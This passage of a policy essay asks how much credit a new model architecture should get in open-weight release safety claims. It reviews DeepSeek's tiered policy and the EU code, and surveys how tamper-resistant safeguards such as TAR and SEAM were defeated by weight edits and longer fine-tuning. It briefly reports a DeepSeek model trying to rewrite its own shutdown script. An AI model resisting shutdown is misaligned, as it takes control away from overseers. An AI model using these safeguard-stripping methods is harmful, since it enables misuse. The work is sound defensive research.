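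Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, including self-harm and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. The remaining test was a fine-tuning study of the models' worst-case abilities, the same general approach as OpenAI's.

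Thinking Machines Lab thinks it is important, but not enough, that a model doesn't advance the most dangerous abilities available. Such a model could still make existing abilities easier to use, so the company also considered how Inkling handles images and sound, how easily people can customise it, and how accessible it is. Wallace and colleagues had named ease of fine-tuning as one factor their test scores left out.

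A developer could legitimately cite a new architecture in arguing for release if it made the model harder to fine-tune, because the model would then be less useful to an attacker than an equally capable one with a standard architecture. But Thinking Machines also wants to offer customisation, and a developer who publishes good tools for customising a model gives attackers the same tools.

The company is interested in reducing dangerous abilities in future models by selecting pretraining data more carefully and by changing models after pretraining. It calls this an open research question. It also proposes releasing models in stages, starting with monitored access through its own service or fine-tuning on its own machines, and widening access only when the evidence supports it. Staging could be particularly useful for a new architecture, because researchers could develop adaptive attacks while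 the company could still withdraw the model.

### DeepSeek's tiers and its safety margin

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing systemic risk. Under the policy, DeepSeek places each new model in one of three tiers for each type of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) sets out the tiers.

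| Tier | How the model compares in that area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Further risk analysis, mitigations and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

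The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and from teams including safety, legal and product. It can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that the teams that evaluate safety must be independent of those that manage releases.

The safety margin is the distance between a model's residual risk (the risk that remains after mitigation) and a red line that it must not cross. The red lines come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), there are five red lines, and each depends on where people deploy the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do.

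DeepSeek doesn't appear to have said how large the margin has to be. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and that it doesn't commit to publishing the full analysis for its top tier. The Chinese technology journalist 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes the margin as internally recorded and says the whole industry still has to work out how to measure it. Outsiders may therefore have no way to check how much of a margin comes from the model's lack of ability and how much from safeguards an attacker could defeat.

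The policy's status is also uncertain. 观察者网 noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December and relied on copies that people had saved.

### What the tiers could miss

Before releasing any weights, DeepSeek has to test the model without the filters that protect its online service. ChinaTechNews cites an evaluation by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the filters on and 40% with them off.

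But turning off the filters doesn't remove the refusals trained into the weights, and it doesn't make an old attack work on a new architecture. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of dangerous skill and the leading closed model scores 80. A new model that could score 70 belongs in L2. If the testers can't get past its refusals on some of the questions, it may score only 55, which puts it in L1. The developer can then release it without the committee's approval.

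The tiers also shift as new models become available. Once a model that scores 70 is available, the next one can score 69 and still count as L1. This is consistent, because anyone who wants a 69 can already download a 70. However, a long series of such releases could greatly increase the overall danger, although each adds little. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. According to 程, DeepSeek's policy requires the company to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one.

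Improvements in closed models relax the rules in a similar way. If the leading closed model's score rises from 80 to 95, an open-weight candidate that scores 85 drops from L3 to L2, even though it is as dangerous as before. It would still need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval, but not the documented margin, which is a condition for L3.

For L2 models, the policy prioritizes mitigations that keep working after release. Resistance that comes from a model's architecture would seem to qualify, but it isn't among the measures 程 lists, which are cleaning the training data, safety training, filters on the online service, model cards and licence terms.

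### Model cards and the EU code

Developers usually publish a model card on the day of release, describing the model's abilities, limits, tests and safeguards. DeepSeek's policy requires one for every general-purpose model. Each card must state the architecture, parameter count and intended uses, among other details. It must also confirm that the company assessed the model under the policy, name the areas of risk, summarise the results and give the reasons for release.

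In this scheme, architecture belongs to the card's technical description, and the case for safety is in a different part. A developer could fill in both correctly without saying whether the tests suited the architecture. For example, it could report a low success rate for established jailbreaks against a diffusion model without mentioning that those attacks were designed for left-to-right models. To interpret that rate, readers would need to know which attacks the developer ran, which of them it had adapted to the architecture, and how many tries it allowed.

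European rules go further for the most capable models. Zhang notes that the EU's AI Act imposes documentation and transparency duties, and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet their obligations. Its safety and security chapter calls for safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. Under the code, developers should account for how they plan to release a model, so safeguards for open-weight models have to withstand people who can change the weights.

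The code also calls for a safety margin when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. Unlike DeepSeek's policy, as far as journalists have described it, the code specifies what the margin should cover, including tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities and safeguards that people later get around. Both problems are likely with a new architecture. A developer who wanted to cite the architecture's resistance to established jailbreaks would need separate evidence about fine-tuning and a reason to expect the resistance to last.

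## How much credit should architecture get in a safety claim?

A new architecture should get no credit for resisting established attacks, and only limited, temporary credit for the resistance that remains after adaptive attacks. Credit here means how much a developer lowers its estimate of a model's risk because of the architecture. If the developer expects 50% of misuse attempts to succeed on a conventional model and 30% on the new one, it is giving the architecture 20 percentage points of credit. A developer that plans to release the weights has to make that judgement beforehand, when outsiders have had the least time to look for attacks.

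### Three policies

The simplest policy to apply is to give architecture zero credit. This assumes either that attackers will eventually remove the resistance an architecture provides or that nobody can tell beforehand how much will last. Developers can't get around the policy by testing with weak attacks, but it ignores lasting differences between architectures. In the RobArch experiments, redesigning a convolutional network raised its accuracy under attack by about nine points at the same size, and a zero-credit policy would treat the two designs as equally robust.

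Even with zero credit, testers still have to adapt their methods to the architecture when they measure dangerous abilities.

A residual-credit policy counts only the resistance left after adaptive attacks. It works only if the testers' best attack is close to the best one anybody will find, which may not be true if they stop too early. Ensemble Everything Everywhere had 32.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the main adaptive step and 10.9% at the end, so a team that stopped at the main step would have credited it with about three times the accuracy that finally remained. The resistance that remains may also come from training, in which case the architecture deserves none of the credit.

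With decaying credit, the developer starts from a measured figure and reduces it on a fixed schedule. This at least accounts for resistance tending to erode, but it relies on the strong assumption that the rate of erosion is known.

### Working through a half-life

Let $C_0$ be the credit at release and $h$ the half-life. After $t$ months the credit is

$$C(t) = C_0 \cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

Suppose a developer claims 40 points of credit at release and assumes a half-life of six months (both figures are invented). After 24 months, the credit has halved four times, to 2.5 points. The table shows how the remaining credit varies with the half-life.

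| Months since release | Half-life of 3 months | Half-life of 6 months | Half-life of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 10 | 20 | 28.3 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 24 | 0.16 | 2.5 | 10 |

After two years, the longest half-life leaves 64 times as much credit as the shortest. The published cases aren't enough to determine which half-life is right, because the same dates give estimates from about one year to nearly five, depending on how many unbroken designs are counted.

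The smooth curve is also misleading about any single model. If the chance of a break is the same every month, $2^{-t/h}$ is the probability that nobody has broken the model yet. After 24 months, the model has probably lost most of its resistance at once, rather than 15/16 of it gradually, and there is a 1/16 chance that it has lost none. A developer should therefore abandon the schedule as soon as someone publishes a working attack.

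Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes the same constant-chance assumption about how long attackers need to find a substitute for a model that its developer withholds. Commey calls the assumption a tractable benchmark and notes that it rules out common shocks. For architectures, a plausible common shock is one new method that breaks many designs in the same week.

Future attackers may also erode robustness faster than past ones did. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, points out that if attackers have a model to do the engineering, tamper resistance mostly raises their costs. A half-life estimated from attacks that people engineered by hand could then be much too long.

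Because open weights stay in circulation, the average credit over their lifetime matters more than the figure on release day. Over $T$ months the average is

$$\bar{C} = C_0\,\frac{h}{T \ln 2}\left(1 - 2^{-T/h}\right)$$

With the invented figures and a five-year lifetime, this is about 5.8 points. A developer who quoted the original 40 would overstate the average protection by a factor of seven.

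### Why average resistance is a poor guide

Even an accurate average can badly understate the risk when the attacker has the weights. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested SEAM, a safeguard meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. Their main attack edited the weights to suppress a refusal direction, without any fine-tuning, and they had 96 variants of it.

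The next table gives the share of harmful requests for which at least one randomly chosen variant worked. The last column gives the share expected from the formula $1-(1-p)^K$ for independent tries with $p = 0.04$.

| Variants tried | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 16% | 18% |
| 10 | 26% | 34% |
| 20 | 39% | 56% |
| 96 | 73% | 98% |

The average variant failed 96% of the time, but an attacker who tried them all got 73% of the requests answered. Retrying helped less than the formula predicts, presumably because some requests resisted nearly every variant. Testers therefore have to measure the effect of retries because they can't calculate it from the first attempt's success rate.

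An attacker who holds the weights can also test variants in advance and use the ones that work best. When Kuo and colleagues picked the variant that had done best on a separate set of practice requests, it succeeded 58% of the time on its own. On HarmBench, another test set, the best single variant from practice succeeded only 8% of the time, but the best five together reached 90%.

One successful attacker can also be enough to give everyone else access. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published in 2026, notes that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users. Suppose that 100 teams try and each has an independent 2% chance of success (again an invented number). Although any given team will probably fail, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%.

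This argument is strongest for refusals, where the attacker runs the model. If a company uses a downloaded image classifier to screen uploads, an attacker may know the weights but can't change the company's copy. Robust accuracy still protects that company, although the attacker can test attacks offline for as long as they like.

### What happened to safeguards built to resist tampering

Researchers have spent several years trying to build safeguards that survive changes to the weights. These safeguards are a useful comparison because their designers planned for attackers from the start.

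Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. The developer looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\mathrm{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\,L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

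The first term is low if the model stays safe after a simulated attack, and the second is low if the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two $\lambda$ values weight these terms. The average covers only the attacks the developer thought to simulate.

The TAR defence looked promising in 2024. Without a defence, Llama-3-8B answered 70.5% of the biology questions correctly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. The TAR version averaged 35.2% across 26 fine-tuning attacks, compared with 25% for random guessing. However, TAR also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that it was less reliable against fine-tuning that trains only a few parameters, which takes less compute.

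In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran three attacks from the TAR paper five times each, changing only the random seed. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third recovered only about 45% accuracy. In the reruns, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the undefended model's accuracy.

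Small deliberate changes to the attack were even more effective. Qi and colleagues found that TAR seemed to rely on fine-tuning being unstable in its first few steps, and that an attack without this instability worked consistently. RepNoise, another safeguard they tested, also failed when they repeated the original attack with new random seeds. Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data restored much of the knowledge each safeguard had supposedly removed, so that knowledge was probably still in the model.

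They also objected to TAR's headline average. The less resource-intensive fine-tuning that got past TAR made up only 2 of the 28 attacks in the version of the TAR paper they examined. If the other 26 had failed completely, the average success rate would have been 7%, even though any attacker could have chosen one of the two that worked. That version claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, while a later version, which cites Qi and colleagues, claims resistance to hundreds.

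In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM with two simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning. They report that success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% (a small model with TAR) and 96% (SEAM). The larger TAR model started higher, complying with 29% of HarmBench requests before any attack. The paper also gives two very different results for one of the attacks, a weight edit, on that model (33% and 77%), so its TAR figures need some caution.

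TAR did keep some resistance in these tests. On another set of requests, the weight edit succeeded 26% of the time against TAR, compared with 85% against the undefended model. But both safeguards had clearly been tested against too narrow a range of attacks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes the same criticism of the field, arguing that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance.

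An attacker can also keep fine-tuning. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, applied six defences to four models and ran the same attack for longer than usual. All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than they started with. Any increase counted, and the smallest was only 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the average was 0.372. On Llama-3.1 at the fastest training setting, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

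The broadest test is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, and nine kinds of tampering. Hossain and colleagues tuned each attack separately for each model and counted only results that preserved at least 90% of the model's score on a general ability test. At least one attack on every model raised harmfulness above 0.74 on the same scale. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but its general ability score was 0.18 even before the attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

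### Do these failures predict what happens to incidental resistance?

Safeguards that researchers optimised against tampering often fail, which suggests that a determined attacker will probably also defeat resistance that nobody planned, though it's unclear how soon. In both cases, the developer commits first and the attacker can study the result with no deadline. Developers making a safety claim should therefore not assume that an architecture's incidental resistance will hold.

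The comparison calls for caution because TAR and its rivals defend against changes to the weights, while most incidental robustness concerns hostile inputs. TamperBench's models are ordinary transformers from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, so the test can't show whether architecture makes tampering harder. Designers may also tune a safeguard to the attacks in their own paper, which inflates its score. This bias shouldn't affect an architecture chosen for speed.

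A more useful predictor may be whether the protection removes a dangerous ability or only obstructs access to it. In their framework, Concordia AI and Z.AI call filtering hazardous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences, because a user can't reactivate an ability that the model never learned. They add that filtering fails if someone later supplies the missing information. OpenAI's disappointing results with gpt-oss suggest that filtering is also hard to do well. Incidental resistance usually leaves the model's knowledge intact, as TAR and RepNoise apparently did, so their record seems more relevant than that of filtering.

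### What evidence should earn credit?

Most importantly, people who understand the architecture should have tried to break it. They need to explain which assumptions of the old attacks no longer hold, and build attacks that don't rely on them. The designers are well placed to help, though outsiders have more reason to succeed. Qi and colleagues made more progress attacking TAR after working out why it stopped some attacks.

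The claim should also state the attacker's resources. Qi and colleagues compare this with burglary ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, so the buyer knows what kind of attack it can resist. An equivalent rating for a model would include the attacker's computing time, working time, expertise, access and number of tries per request.

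TamperBench shows how much a defence's results can depend on the strength of the attack. The Booster defence reduced harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 when Hossain and colleagues deliberately weakened the attack. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every defence and model in that experiment. Both results are correct, but a developer who reported only the first, without stating the attack's strength, would badly mislead readers.

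Unlike a safecracker, who risks arrest with every extra minute and has to start again on the next safe, someone with a model's weights has no such time pressure, and a successful attack works on every copy. Casper and colleagues accordingly argue that anti-tampering techniques can at best make harmful fine-tuning onerous enough. The attack budget therefore has to be large, and the developer should show how the success rate changes as the budget increases. If the rate is still rising when the budget is used up, the final rate isn't an upper bound.

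To credit the architecture itself, the developer needs to compare the model with a conventional one that has the same data, size and safety training, and have the same testers attack both with equal effort. Otherwise, a tester could easily credit the wrong feature. The robustness gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, for example, closed after one change of activation function.

A safety claim is much more credible when its mechanism has been tested. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that suppressing one refusal direction was enough to disable refusal in four models. They then trained models to refuse through several independent directions and checked that suppressing one no longer disabled the rest. Six kinds of jailbreak succeeded against these models 1.6% of the time on average. This is a training method, but a claim about architecture should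 meet the same standard. By contrast, the account of denoising by He and colleagues predicted that later steps would correct an early agreement, but in tests by Wang and colleagues they often didn't.

Even a confirmed mechanism deserves credit only against the kinds of attack that were tested. Coalson and Hong's six attacks all work through prompts, so the 1.6% is no evidence about robustness to fine-tuning.

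Certificates deserve full credit inside their stated limits, which are usually narrow. A colour image 224 pixels on each side has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. If an attacker changes every value by the same amount $a$, the Euclidean length of the change is $a\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about $388a$. A certificate with a radius of 2.0 therefore covers such a change only up to 0.005 per value, which is 1.3 brightness levels out of 255. The certificate also applies only to the certified model, so it no longer holds if someone fine-tunes the weights or leaves out the smoothing step.

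Finally, credit should lapse when the model changes. The framework advises developers to retest affected components after any material change in architecture, training data, later training, tools or form of release. Adding a few attention layers to a state-space model, for instance, could remove one weakness and introduce another, so earlier results, good or bad, may no longer hold.

### The case for giving some credit

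One problem with giving architecture no credit is that it treats delaying attackers as worthless, when a few months could let defenders fix vulnerable software or prepare for a new kind of fraud.

The value of delay depends on which attackers it slows. Commey's model of withholding separates sophisticated attackers, who can find another route, from opportunistic ones, who mostly can't. In that model, even removable safeguards have some value because they deter casual misuse. Architectural resistance probably works similarly, since a skilled team can write its own adaptive attack while casual users have to wait for someone to publish one.

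Delay also helps only if defenders finish in time. If the first break arrives at a constant rate $\lambda$ and defenders complete their work at a constant rate $\mu$, the probability that the defenders finish first is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}$$

A half-life of six months gives $\lambda = \ln 2/6 \approx 0.116$ per month. Defenders who need 12 months on average would finish first 42% of the time, and those who need three months would finish first 74% of the time. A developer who wants credit for delay should therefore say who will use the time and for what, and show that the delay is long enough to matter. In most of the defended runs that Zloczower and colleagues measured, harmfulness rose over the same range of training as in the undefended models.

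A blanket rule would ignore the fact that some resistance does persist. One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness on the model Zephyr at or below 0.069 throughout all three attacks. But the defended Zephyr scored only 0.425 on general ability before the attack, compared with 0.664 without the defence, and Zloczower and colleagues say they can't tell whether the resistance would survive a longer attack. I think this result deserves some credit, but not much, and a new architecture with similar resistance and no loss of ability would deserve more.

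The best argument against giving architecture zero credit is that developers would have no safety reason to prefer safer designs to faster ones, and nobody would have much reason to pay for the tests. Residual credit largely avoids this problem because it still rewards designs that hold up. Credit for surviving old attacks would instead reward unfamiliarity, which every new architecture has and which makes proper testing harder.

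A sensible rule would therefore give architecture no credit at first, give it residual credit once the tests are good enough, and set a date when that credit expires unless someone renews the tests. An expiry date accounts for decay, as a half-life would, but doesn't require knowing the rate, which no one knows.

### Two statements for an imaginary release

Suppose a company is about to release Heron-20B, an imaginary diffusion language model. All the figures below are invented. A weak safety statement might read:

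> Heron-20B's diffusion architecture makes it inherently resistant to jailbreaks. In extensive testing, leading attacks succeeded on only 4% of harmful requests.

This could be perfectly accurate about the 4% and still mean almost nothing, because it mentions no adaptive attack, budget or control. A better statement would be:

> Established attacks succeeded on 4% of harmful requests, but we claim no credit for this because they were designed for models that write from left to right. We then gave two outside teams full knowledge of the architecture, the weights, 30 days and 5,000 GPU-hours each. With up to 100 tries per request, their best input attack succeeded on 71% of 400 requests. With the same budget, they reached 78% on a left-to-right model of the same size, with the same data and safety training. The difference is 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 13. We have not confirmed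 what causes it, so we claim only 1 point of credit. Fine-tuning removed nearly all refusals from both models, so this claim does not cover modified weights. We based our decision to release on tests of what the fine-tuned model can do. The claim expires in six months, or earlier if we change the architecture or training, or if anyone publishes a stronger attack.

The longer statement is much less flattering, but a reader could check it and know when to stop relying on it. It also shows how little the architecture contributes. At a 71% success rate, someone who wants an answer to a particular harmful request will probably get it, and the one point credited to the architecture would hardly change a decision about release.
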